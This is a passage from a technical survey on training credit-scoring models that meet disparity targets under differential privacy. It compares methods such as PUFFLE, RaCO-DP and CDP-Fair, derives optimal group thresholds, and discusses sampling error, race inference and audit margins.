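| ACS Income | 1 | 0.236 | 0.055 | 78.2% | 77.6% |

Disparity fell by about 76% or 77% in all three cases. The reduction lowered accuracy by 15 points on the Dutch data but by less than one point on ACS Income, even though both started with similar disparities and used the same privacy budget and the same simple type of model.

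The difference probably has less to do with privacy noise than with how the researchers divided the records. On the Dutch data, private training without a fairness target kept accuracy at 80.9%, while fairness training without privacy reached a disparity of 0.054 but lowered accuracy to 62%. Half of the Dutch clients had no examples of some kinds of people, whereas the American states kept all of theirs. A bank could not have predicted the loss of accuracy from its starting disparity, and would have had to train the models to find out.

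With a self-adjusting λ, the ACS Income model missed the 0.06 target at ε = 1, with a disparity of 0.067 and 77.1% accuracy. Across the three datasets, two privacy budgets and five targets, the models with a self-adjusting λ met the target on the test data in 24 of 30 cases, and those with a fixed λ in 26. All the misses were smaller than 0.02. The self-adjusting λ did not make the models more reliable in these tests. The fixed λ seems to have done well largely because the tuning rule rejects any value that leaves too wide a gap.

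### Why λ can overshoot

Some of the self-adjusting models ended far below their disparity targets. On ACS Income at ε = 1, a model with a target of 0.20 reached 0.055, while its fixed-λ counterpart reached 0.193. The extra reduction lowered accuracy only slightly on that dataset, but it could lower accuracy substantially on one like the Dutch data.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. A self-adjusting λ adds up past violations, so it becomes very large after a long period above the target. It then takes time to come back down, and keeps pushing disparity down after the model has met the target. Momentum, which PUFFLE uses, does not fix this and can make it worse.

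They propose a PI controller, a standard rule in control engineering, which changes λ according to both the current violation and whether the violation is growing or shrinking. The next table continues the earlier example, with a target of 0.06, a momentum of 0.5 and every step size set to 1. Both rules start by raising λ by 0.10.

| Measured disparity | Change in λ with momentum | Change in λ with a PI controller |
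|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.12 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| 0.06 | +0.055 | −0.06 |

At the second reading, the violation is 0.06, down from 0.10. The PI controller adds 0.06 to λ and then subtracts 0.04 because the violation is shrinking. By the time the model reaches the target, the controller is already lowering λ, while the momentum rule is still raising it.

Ramirez and colleagues tried this damping on a problem like the three-model example, where no fixed λ works. A self-adjusting λ did not converge without damping, but with enough damping it reached the right solution at every limit they tested.

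A PI controller might improve PUFFLE, but these tests did not include privacy noise. The controller responds to the difference between successive readings, and each reading in PUFFLE has its own noise. Sohrabi and colleagues smooth the readings with a moving average, which would help, but a bank would need to check that the smoothed readings still change quickly enough to prevent overshooting. PUFFLE also restarts λ at 0 or 1 in each round, which may contribute to the problem, and a controller alone would not fix that.

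### Other methods that accept a target

*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that takes a stated tolerance, also written α, and raises its penalty weights while the gap exceeds it. Corbucci and colleagues overlook this method when they say that, to their knowledge, no private federated method before PUFFLE let users set the final level of unfairness. The weights never decrease, although an extra penalty that grows with the violation helps to steady training. Clients can take only one training step before they report to the server, so the method needs more communication than PUFFLE.

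The most useful later method for a single bank is RaCO-DP, from the 2025 paper by Yaghini and colleagues. The builder sets the largest acceptable disparity, and the method keeps a separate λ for each combination of group and prediction. Each round, it counts how many people in each group the model would approve or refuse, with a 70% predicted chance of approval counting as 0.7 of an approval. It then adds noise to these counts. The noise can be small because each person belongs to only one group and adds a total of 1 to the counts.

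RaCO-DP uses the noisy counts as the group sizes needed for each record's gradient, which solves the problem of gradients that depend on the whole batch. It also uses them to measure disparity when updating every λ, without further privacy loss. Noise distorts the counts of small groups most, so RaCO-DP works best with large batches.

On Adult, the income dataset, RaCO-DP consistently met its stated targets. On several tabular datasets, it was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same disparity, and each training step took less than twice as long as with DP-SGD. On CelebA, a larger network reached 90% accuracy with a disparity of 0.10 at ε = 1, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. The comparison with PUFFLE is loose because only PUFFLE had to train across 150 separate clients, but it suggests that much of the accuracy PUFFLE lost was avoidable.

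RaCO-DP can still miss a target because of clipping. The gradients that push the model towards the target grow with λ, but clipping limits their size. In one test without privacy noise, Yaghini and colleagues required a model to find every high earner in the Adult data. With a clipping bound of 2 or less, the model missed more than 60% of them, and it met the requirement only when the bound reached about 12.5. If a model keeps missing its target, it is worth trying a larger clipping bound before concluding that noise is the cause, although a larger bound also requires more noise.

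Settings still have to be tuned when the target is stated in advance. Yaghini and colleagues used 200 tuning runs to choose theirs, but their privacy proof covers only one training run.

*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the builder set a tolerance in advance, but its differential privacy covers only the sensitive attribute. Each client randomly changes some people's recorded group before training, which makes the disparity look smaller than it is. With two groups and ε = 1, 73% of the recorded groups are correct. By the paper's formula, a true disparity of 0.10 then appears as 0.046, so the model would seem to meet a target of 0.05. A builder can correct for this on average, because the amount of random change is known, but the correction also magnifies sampling error.

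On Adult at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, FedPF had an average gap between groups of about 0.71, far above the tolerances of 0.01 and 0.1 that Sun and colleagues tested. This was the second-smallest gap among five methods, although they claim the smallest in their abstract.

*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) proposes a method for several servers and a simpler one for a single server, and proves guarantees for privacy, disparity and loss of accuracy together. The analysis separates the accuracy lost by meeting a disparity target without privacy from the additional accuracy lost by meeting it privately.

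### Fixing the target first or mapping first

If the bank fixes a disparity target before training, everyone can see how much accuracy it gives up to meet the target. The bank might report that reaching a disparity of 0.06 lowered accuracy from 87% to 80%, and its customers, shareholders or regulator could then argue about whether that was worth it. If the bank looks at a frontier first, it may prefer a model with a disparity of 0.11 and adopt 0.11 as its target. Nobody outside the bank could tell that it had chosen the target to fit the model.

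Ficiu and colleagues, who developed the guided search PFairDP, object that people rarely know enough to pick good limits by hand. In their example, a census bureau wants to release a model trained on its records. If it trains only to one chosen pair of limits, it may never learn that slightly different limits would have allowed a much better model. A frontier also gives the bureau something concrete to discuss with the people who will use the model.

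This objection is strong against training for one target and stopping there, but weaker against using targets at all. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a builder who varies the limit can reach every point on the frontier, including models like B that no fixed λ produces. Ficiu and colleagues also assume that the bureau can retrain as often as it needs to before the release, which its privacy budget may not allow.

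Fixing the target first is the better way to decide how much disparity is acceptable, although mapping the trade-off first is better for finding out what is possible. The bank can get most of the benefits of both by setting a maximum disparity before it sees any results.

1. The people responsible write down the largest disparity they would defend in public, say 0.10, along with the privacy budget and the lowest useful accuracy.
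2. The engineers map a rough frontier on public or older data, training to several targets at or below 0.10.
3. The people responsible choose the final target. They can tighten the original limit freely, but if they want to loosen it, they have to record the reason.
4. The engineers train on the private records, aiming slightly below the final target. PUFFLE's misses suggest a margin of about 0.02, so they would aim for 0.04 if the target is 0.06.
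5. The bank publishes the original limit, the final target and the disparity the model reached.

This procedure is a reasonable compromise, although none of the studies discussed here has tested it against either of the simpler approaches. Its weakest step is estimating the rough frontier. A bank that estimated it on ACS Income would expect to cut its disparity by three-quarters with almost no loss of accuracy, but might lose 15 points if its own records behaved like the Dutch ones.

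If the full training run loses much more accuracy than expected, the engineers should first check whether the search failed. One sign of this is that a model trained to a tighter target is more accurate, as happened on CelebA. If λ stays at its maximum while the gap remains too wide, this suggests that the model cannot meet the target with its present data and settings. The decision then goes back to the people who set the target.

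## Calculating the price of each constraint

If a bank's model loses seven points of accuracy in meeting its disparity target, the loss could come from the target itself, privacy noise or a poor search for settings. The bank can calculate the smallest accuracy loss possible for any classifier that meets the target, and attribute any loss beyond that to other causes.

### The best classifier under a disparity target

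Suppose the bank knew each applicant's true chance of repaying. With no disparity target, it would make the fewest errors by approving everyone whose chance is above one half. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the best rule under a target has the same form, except that each group gets its own threshold. The bank should approve an applicant from group a if

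$$\text{chance of repaying} > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau(2a-1)}{2\pi_a}$$

Here a is 1 for the group with the higher approval rate and 0 for the other, and π_a is the group's share of applicants. Since 2a − 1 is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, a positive τ makes approval harder in the favoured group and easier in the other. The right τ is the smallest one that brings the disparity down to the target. (One corollary in the paper prints the denominator as π_a instead of 2π_a, which would double the shift.)

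Suppose the favoured group makes up 30% of applicants, the other group makes up 70%, and τ = 0.06. The favoured group's threshold is 0.5 + 0.06/0.6 = 0.60, and the other group's is 0.5 − 0.06/1.4, or about 0.457. The favoured group's threshold moves further because each decision changes a smaller group's approval rate more.

### The exchange rate

τ is also the rate at which the error rate rises as the disparity is reduced. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 applicants are in the favoured group. To lower the disparity by 0.01, the bank could refuse 30 more people in that group, choosing those just above the threshold. Each has a 60% chance of repaying, so refusing them is wrong 60% of the time, while approving them would be wrong 40% of the time. The 30 refusals therefore add 30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6 errors on average.

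The bank could instead approve 70 more people in the other group, each with a 45.7% chance of repaying. Approving them is wrong 54.3% of the time and refusing them is wrong 45.7% of the time, so this also adds 70 × 0.086 = 6 errors. The two changes must add the same number of errors. Otherwise, the bank could reach the same disparity with fewer errors by making more of whichever change adds fewer.

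Changing the disparity by a small amount d through group a requires changing the decisions on a share π_a × d of all applicants. Each changed decision adds τ/π_a expected errors, so the group's share, π_a, cancels and the error changes by τ × d. With τ = 0.06, loosening the target by 0.01 raises accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. In penalised training, τ is the penalty weight λ at which this classifier would have the lowest total of error and penalty.

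Accuracy falls faster as the target tightens, because the bank has to change decisions on people whose chances are further from even. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives figures for the Adult income data without privacy, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The last column shows the accuracy lost by tightening the target from the value in the row above.

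| Target | Disparity reached | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 80.8% | |
| 0.12 | 0.115 | 80.7% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.08 | 0.074 | 80.3% | 0.2 |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.033 | 79.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 79.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.00 | 0.008 | 79.1% | 0.3 |

Reducing disparity by 0.01 lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points when the fairness constraint is loose and by about 0.15 points when it is tight. Reducing disparity from 0.14 to zero lowers accuracy by 1.7 points.

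A target does not reduce accuracy if it is looser than the natural gap, which is the disparity of the best unrestricted classifier. In that case τ is zero and both thresholds stay at one half. If the natural gap is 0.24, a bank gains no accuracy by loosening its target from 0.30 to 0.40. A target just below 0.24 reduces accuracy very little, because the people whose decisions change are almost equally likely to default or repay.

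Xue and Yu use the fact that τ cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population. The second group makes up 20% of the bank's applicants, so reducing the disparity by 0.01 lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The bank could always achieve that reduction by approving an extra 1% of the second group at random, which changes 0.2% of all decisions, and each change adds at most one error. The perfect loan classifier reaches this limit, since closing its gap of 0.20 lowered accuracy by four points.

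The ceiling helps identify failed training. On the Dutch census data, Corbucci and colleagues cut disparity from 0.246 to 0.058 and lost 15 points of accuracy. The smaller of two groups is at most half the population, so a builder who could use the sensitive attribute in decisions could have made the same cut while losing at most 9.4 points, half the reduction in disparity. Over five points of the loss therefore came from how they trained the model.

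The same reasoning works for equal opportunity, with different thresholds. In the bank's example, people who would repay make up 48% of all applicants in the first group and 8% in the second. An exchange rate of 0.02 then gives thresholds of 0.511 for the first group and 0.444 for the second, and narrowing the gap in approval rates between applicants who would repay in the two groups by 0.01 lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

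These prices are accurate only if the estimated chances of repayment are accurate. If people with a score of 0.60 actually repay 70% of the time, refusing one of them adds 0.4 expected errors, twice the calculated 0.2. The bank should check that its scores match repayment rates in each group before it reports any prices.

### A private version of the rule

A real bank has to estimate the chances and τ from customers' records. CDP-Fair (Xue and Yu, March 2026) is meant to do this privately for a bank that holds all its data in one place.

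1. Split the N records at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to estimate each group's share and each applicant's chance of repaying, with noise added to both. The chance is a weighted average of the outcomes of similar customers in the same group.
3. Use the second half to work out the disparity that each value of τ would produce. Disparity never rises as τ rises, so the results form a descending curve.
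4. Draw one random number and shift the whole curve up or down by that amount.
5. Choose the τ closest to zero at which the shifted curve is between −α and α, where α is the disparity target.

Each record belongs to only one half, so the bank can spend the full privacy budget on both. The random shift has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

where m is the number of people from the smaller group in the second half. With 50,000 records, 20% of them from the second group, m is 5,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the typical shift is 0.002, well below the ordinary sampling error of about 0.008. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.019. With only 1,000 records, it would be almost 0.10 even at ε = 1, which is larger than most disparity targets.

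With high probability, the disparity of the finished classifier is at most α plus terms of order N^(−1/2) and 1/(Nε), ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from sampling error and the second from privacy noise. Four times as much data halves the first term and quarters the second. A bank that wants to keep the true disparity below a given level therefore has to set α slightly below that level.

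The privacy proof has a gap, though. Differential privacy has to hold for every set of possible outputs, but the proof covers only sets of the form "τ is at most this value". The curve changes only at values corresponding to the scores of people in the second half, so the chosen τ reveals one person's score.

With 9,000 records and ε = 1, as in one of the simulations, the method has a roughly 1% to 3% chance of stopping at a given person close to the crossing point. If that person's record were very different, the chance would be zero. The privacy definition allows a drop to zero only for probabilities up to δ, which was about one in 20 million. CDP-Fair as written therefore does not appear to provide the privacy claimed for it.

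FDP-Fair, the version for several servers, avoids this problem. It divides the range of scores into fixed intervals, adds noise to the number of people in each one, and uses only these noisy counts to choose τ from a fixed grid. A bank with one server can use it too.

### The four parts of the excess error

Xue and Yu compare their classifier with the best one that meets the target, so the extra errors they measure are in addition to the accuracy lost by meeting the target. A classifier that slightly misses the target could be more accurate than the best one that meets it. Xue and Yu avoid counting this as an improvement by using a measure from Zeng and colleagues that adds a penalty for any extra disparity at the exchange rate τ.

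For a single server, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\underbrace{N^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{2\beta+d}}}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{(N\varepsilon)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{\beta+d}}}_{\text{privacy}} + \underbrace{N^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{2\gamma}}}_{\text{fairness}} + \underbrace{(N\varepsilon)^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}}}_{\text{privacy's effect on fairness}}$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, such as income and debt. β measures how smoothly the chance of repaying changes with them, and γ is higher when fewer applicants are close to the thresholds.

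The classification term is the error from estimating everyone's chances from limited data, and the privacy term is the error from adding noise to those estimates. The fairness term is the error from finding τ from a sample, and the last term is the error from using a noisy disparity curve to find it. The last two terms disappear when the target is looser than the natural gap.

The formula shows which losses in accuracy the bank could reduce with more data, but not their size in percentage points, because it leaves out constants. The table gives the factor by which each term shrinks when the bank has ten times as many records, with β and γ both equal to 1.

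| Term | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Privacy | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Fairness | 10 | 10 |
| Privacy's effect on fairness | 100 | 100 |

With enough data, finding the thresholds privately adds little error. Estimating the chances is much harder, especially with many features. The fairness term can be larger than the classification term only if very few applicants are near the thresholds, because the disparity curve is then almost flat and the point where it crosses the target is hard to find.

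Both privacy terms depend on ε only through the product εN, so a bank that halves its privacy budget ε can keep these terms the same by doubling its number of records N.

### What the tests found

Xue and Yu first tested CDP-Fair on simulated people with two features, 30% of them in the smaller group. The best unrestricted classifier had an error of 0.106 and a disparity of 0.559. The upper bound on τ implies that removing this disparity completely could lower accuracy by up to 16.8 percentage points.

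The experiments used 5,000 to 9,000 training records and values of ε from 0.75 to 4, with 200 repetitions of each test. The average disparity stayed below the target throughout. Loosening the disparity target lowered the error until the target no longer constrained the model, then the error levelled off. More records or a larger ε brought the error closer to the best achievable.

Another test divided 7,200 records among one to five servers. FDP-Fair made more errors as the number of servers grew, because each server had less data and added its own noise. With one server, it performed almost exactly like CDP-Fair, so a bank using one server would lose little by choosing FDP-Fair for its sounder privacy.

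On the Adult dataset, the classifiers predicted high income from age, type of employer and education, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Classifiers without a fairness step had disparities far above the tighter targets, while CDP-Fair and FDP-Fair stayed below them. The private classifiers made more errors than the non-private fair one, but the difference narrowed as ε grew.

The law school data, with white and non-white applicants as the groups, gave similar results with one exception. After the target became too loose to affect the non-private classifier, the disparity of the private classifiers kept rising as the target was loosened further. Privacy noise had apparently widened the gap that exists without a fairness target by pushing one group's approval rate towards zero. A target that doesn't reduce accuracy without privacy can therefore still reduce it when ε is small.

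The ε values in the simulations are probably too low. Xue and Yu used the exact group shares without adding noise. They also averaged two classifiers, with the roles of the two halves of the data swapped between them. This used each record twice, which can double the privacy loss.

### Assumptions and group-specific thresholds

The accuracy guarantee requires that the chance of repaying changes smoothly with the features, that the data cover every combination of features, and that neither group is too small. The disparity must also change steadily as τ moves past its best value, and the natural gap must not be just below the target.

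These conditions suit a handful of numerical features better than the hundreds a lender may hold. But CDP-Fair's disparity guarantee holds no matter how the bank estimates the probabilities, so a bank could take its scores from a network trained with DP-SGD and use only CDP-Fair's threshold step. The formula for excess error would then no longer apply.

A more serious obstacle is that the rule uses each applicant's group to make the decision. UK law may treat this as direct discrimination, and *Differentially Private Fair Learning* acknowledges that a similar correction can be viewed as "disparate treatment".

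Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule for a builder who cannot use group membership at decision time. Xue and Yu suggest predicting the group from the other features, but a court might object to that as well. If the bank cannot lawfully use separate thresholds, the calculation still gives a lower bound on the error at each target, though the bank may be unable to reach it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

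Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates across groups, even for a procedure that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in the proof. The proof requires a classifier that becomes unfair after a small change in the population, but the classifier it uses stays fair.

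Agarwal then proved a stronger result for δ = 0. If a private procedure is certain to produce a classifier that is even approximately fair, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

The proof extends the one-record argument that Xian and colleagues summarize. The bank could turn its dataset into any other by changing one record at a time, so any classifier it might produce from its own data would have to be fair in every population. But if a classifier approves some kind of applicant from one group and refuses some kind from the other, its disparity is 1 in a population of only those two kinds.

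The theorem applies only when the target must be met with certainty, so it doesn't cover a procedure that meets its target with 99.9% probability. With 1,000 records and ε = 1, the probability of getting a classifier suited to a completely different dataset could be as low as e^(−1000), and that would still be a failure under the theorem. Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private classifier can be approximately fair with high probability, and Xue and Yu give the same kind of fairness guarantee. The theorems therefore rule out exact fairness and any limit that the bank promises to meet without fail, but they don't rule out an approximate target.

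Exact fairness can greatly reduce accuracy even without a privacy constraint. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four kinds of people, described here as loan applicants.

| Group | Share of all applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 80% |
| First | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 12.5% | 75% |
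| Second | 37.5% | 45% |

Approving everyone is correct 65% of the time. Refusing only the last kind of applicant raises accuracy to 68.75%, but the bank then approves all of the first group's good borrowers and only 36% of the second group's. No classifier with exactly equal opportunity is more accurate than approving everyone. If the bank allowed a gap of 0.05 between the two groups' approval rates for good borrowers, it could refuse about 8% of the last kind of applicant and gain 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

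The impossibility result has exceptions when the number of places is limited. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) identifies conditions under which a standard private selection method also achieves perfect equal opportunity.

### How far privacy can move the disparity

A more reassuring theorem limits how much privacy can change a model's fairness. Xue and Yu cite it from *Differential privacy has bounded impact on fairness in classification*, a 2023 paper by Mangold and others. The theorem covers fairness measures that change by only a limited amount when the model's parameters change slightly. Privacy noise moves the parameters less when there is more data, so the private model's disparity gets closer to the non-private model's.

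This result is compatible with the large accuracy losses that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found for rare groups, because a bound can be loose when a group has few records or many people near the cut-off. It also does not establish whether the disparity is acceptable. If the non-private model has a gap of 0.24, then under the theorem a private model trained on enough data should have a gap of about 0.24 too.

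### Changing the target after training

A regulator might tighten its limit on disparity after the bank has trained its model. The estimated chances do not depend on that limit, so the bank can keep them and find a new τ. Disparity never rises as τ increases, so the bank can use a binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step and takes about 16 steps for 50,000 records.

However, a model trained only for accuracy can lose more accuracy when the bank changes its thresholds than a model trained for the new target would. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (June 2026) presents a training method called Guidance to Fairest-Boundary to reduce this loss. It trains the model to place people close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Loosening the limit slightly can then change more decisions, so the classifier regains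 accuracy sooner.

On real datasets, this method gave a better trade-off than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every new target. It does not include differential privacy.

In a private system, every new search of the customers' records uses more of the privacy budget. With FDP-Fair, the bank can avoid repeated searches by storing the noisy counts and using them to find τ for any number of targets without further privacy loss. The bank could then show its board the exchange rate at each target before the board chooses one.

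## Checking that a model meets its targets

A bank can prove the privacy guarantee of its training procedure whatever the customers' records contain, but it can only estimate disparity from a sample of people, and the true figure can change when different people apply. Yaghini and colleagues point out that differential privacy often doesn't depend on the data, whereas fairness methods often do. Corbucci and colleagues therefore call PUFFLE's disparity target a "desired value" and give no formal bound on the disparity among new people.

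A reviewer checks ε by reading the code and training logs to confirm that the bank ran the procedure described in the proof. Checking disparity requires test data, often more than the bank has.

### Sampling error

Suppose the test data contain 4,000 applicants from the first group and 400 from the second, and the model approves about 30% of each. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{400} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{4000}} \approx 0.024$$

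A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.047, on either side of the measured gap. Confirming a disparity target of 0.05 requires the whole interval to fit between −0.05 and 0.05, so the measured gap would have to be below 0.003. Even a model with no disparity would pass that test only about one time in ten.

Nearly all of this error comes from the smaller group. To measure the gap to within 0.01, the bank would need about 8,100 people from that group, even with unlimited data on the other. If the groups were equal in size, it would need about 16,100 from each.

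Measures that use only some of the applicants are even less certain. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, compares how well a model identifies diabetes patients of different racial groups who return to hospital. One group had only 43 return visits, by 38 patients, and another had only 31, by 24 patients. If the model found about half of the visits in each group, the interval for the difference between the two groups would be about ±0.23, and repeat visits by the same patient make it wider.

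Many fairness tools calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample at random and records how much the gap varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that this is unreliable for very small groups. If a model refuses all ten members of a group, every redrawn sample has an approval rate of zero, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the group's rate. Yet a model with a true approval rate of 20% for that group would refuse all ten members about 11% of the time.

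### Results close to the target

A result close to the target can change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *Same Model, Different People* compared each trained model's results under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic. In one set of tests, the pass-or-fail result changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval contained the limit of 0.05, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

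A stricter test, which requires strong evidence that the gap is below 0.05, was more sensitive. One employment model had a gap between the sexes of 0.039, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.046. It passed comfortably at full precision but failed after conversion to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make models run faster. The bank should therefore test the version it will use.

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that most methods report uncertainty without helping anyone decide whether to correct the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. A bank can set rules for this decision before it sees the results. If the whole uncertainty interval is within the target, the model passes, and if the whole interval is outside, the bank corrects the model. If the interval includes the target limit, the bank should treat the result as unproven and collect more data. If it passed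 models with unproven results, it could help any model pass by testing fewer people, because smaller samples give wider intervals.

### Privacy noise in the measurement

A published disparity figure reveals something about the people in the test data, so the bank may need to add noise to it. With 400 people in the smaller group, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, CDP-Fair's noise formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.048, twice the sampling error. The noise and the sampling error are independent, so the combined standard error is √(0.024² + 0.048²), or 0.054, and the interval grows to ±0.106. If the measured gap is 0.05, the true gap could then be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.06 in the other direction.

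More data reduces the noise faster than it reduces the sampling error. In this table, the larger group is always ten times the size of the smaller one.

| People in the smaller group | Sampling error | Privacy noise | 95% interval with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.048 | ±0.106 |
| 1,600 | 0.012 | 0.012 | ±0.033 |
| 4,000 | 0.008 | 0.005 | ±0.018 |
| 8,100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | ±0.011 |

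When the groups differ this much in size, the formula overestimates how far changing one record can move the gap. The change is at most about 1/400 + 1/4,000, or 0.00275, but the formula uses 2/400, or 0.005. If the bank treats the group sizes as public, it needs only just over half as much noise, and the interval for the smallest sample shrinks to about ±0.07.

An outside auditor faces the same trade-off. *P2NIA* (2025) tests a way for auditors to measure a platform's disparity under differential privacy. The method's estimates became less accurate as ε fell, but on the Adult income data they were more accurate at every ε tested than those of an auditor who could only query the model.

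### Leaving a margin

Because of these errors, a model trained to exactly 0.05 will usually fail a check against 0.05. Suppose the reviewer accepts a model only if the top of the interval is below the target, and the test data contain 4,000 and 40,000 people, with the noise in the table. A model with a true disparity of 0.032 would pass only half the time. To pass four times in five, its true disparity has to be about

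$$\text{target} - 2.8 \times \text{combined standard error} = 0.05 - 2.8 \times 0.009 \approx 0.025$$

On the Adult data, tightening a strict target by 0.01 lowered accuracy by about 0.15 points, so a margin of this size would lower it by about 0.4 points. A larger test sample would let the bank use a smaller margin and lose less accuracy. With groups of 400 and 4,000, the margin would be larger than the target itself, so no model could pass reliably.

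This margin allows only for errors in the check. Training can miss its target too, so a bank using CDP-Fair also has to allow for the excess disparity in Xue and Yu's guarantee. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers with more than two categories. In that result, the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to log(N)/√N, where N is the number of records. Both results leave out constants, so neither gives a number for this extra margin. The bank can estimate it by training several models on older data and recording how far each one misses the target.

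### When the sensitive attribute is missing

All of these calculations assume that the bank knows each applicant's group. Often it doesn't, so it has to infer the group or ask people. The usual way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname s with the area g where they live. The probability that the person belongs to racial group r is

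$$\Pr(r \mid s,g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. One in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the applicant has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6) ≈ 27% chance of being Black.

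*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG gives the wrong race for 15.1% of Florida voters. Errors at this rate can seriously distort a measured gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares inferred and self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. The study gave each voter the most likely label from a version of BISG that also uses first names. The labels were correct for 81% of voters, but the method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and about 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

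Suppose the bank approves 60% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, and labelling errors occur at those rates whether or not an applicant is approved. The approval rates would appear to be 57% and 41%, so a true gap of 0.24 would look like 0.16. A true gap of 0.07 would look like 0.046 and seem to meet a target of 0.05.

Errors in inferred race can also make a gap look bigger, because they depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by inferred race. After adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment, the gaps were $1.74 and $2.27, so the error remained. Premiums in these data vary by location but not by driving record or credit history, so they may be unusually sensitive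 to this problem. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending by Greenwald and others in which errors in inferred race biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that the accuracy of inferred race labels is only weakly related to the accuracy of the resulting disparity estimate, so a better method of inferring race may not improve the estimate. The estimate depends more on which people the method mislabels and how the model treats them. Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus and others showing that inferred labels generally can't determine the exact disparity, only a range that contains it. The bank should report that range and check its method on any customers whose self-reported race it holds.

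### Measuring gaps without collecting a list

LinkedIn measures racial gaps in its ranking systems without keeping a table of members' races. About 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, too few and too self-selected to represent everyone. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the testing team has the information about race and the product team has the model's results.

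1. The testing team randomly changes 5.26% of the self-reported answers, which gives ε = 4.5 for each person's answer. It combines the answers with BISG probabilities and lowers the most confident ones, so that nobody can tell which members reported their race.
2. Both teams encrypt their lists of members in a way that lets them match people without revealing who they are.
3. The product team encrypts the model's results with a method that allows addition without decryption. The testing team adds them up for each racial group, weighting every member by the probability that they belong to it.
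4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The teams repeat the sums on 1,000 redrawn samples to calculate intervals. The ε of 4.5 covers only the self-reported answers. The final totals have no added noise, so LinkedIn also relies on minimum group sizes and internal rules to stop anyone from working out one person's data by comparing two reports.

Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two ranking systems. For one system, they compared recommendation quality across six racial and ethnic groups and found that the confidence intervals all overlapped. This is weak evidence of fairness, since wide intervals overlap easily. When two estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the estimates is about 40% larger than an ordinary significance test requires. A bank with a disparity target should calculate a confidence interval for the gap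 between groups.

The process also excluded members outside the United States and those in some states with stricter privacy laws. Every group's score in the test was below 80% of the system's score on its full test data, which suggests that the people measured were not typical of its users.

### What the law allowed in late 2026

In 2026, the EU loosened its limits on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets providers of high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's credit, "exceptionally process" sensitive data such as race or health when this is strictly necessary for that purpose. The article took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the privacy association IAPP.

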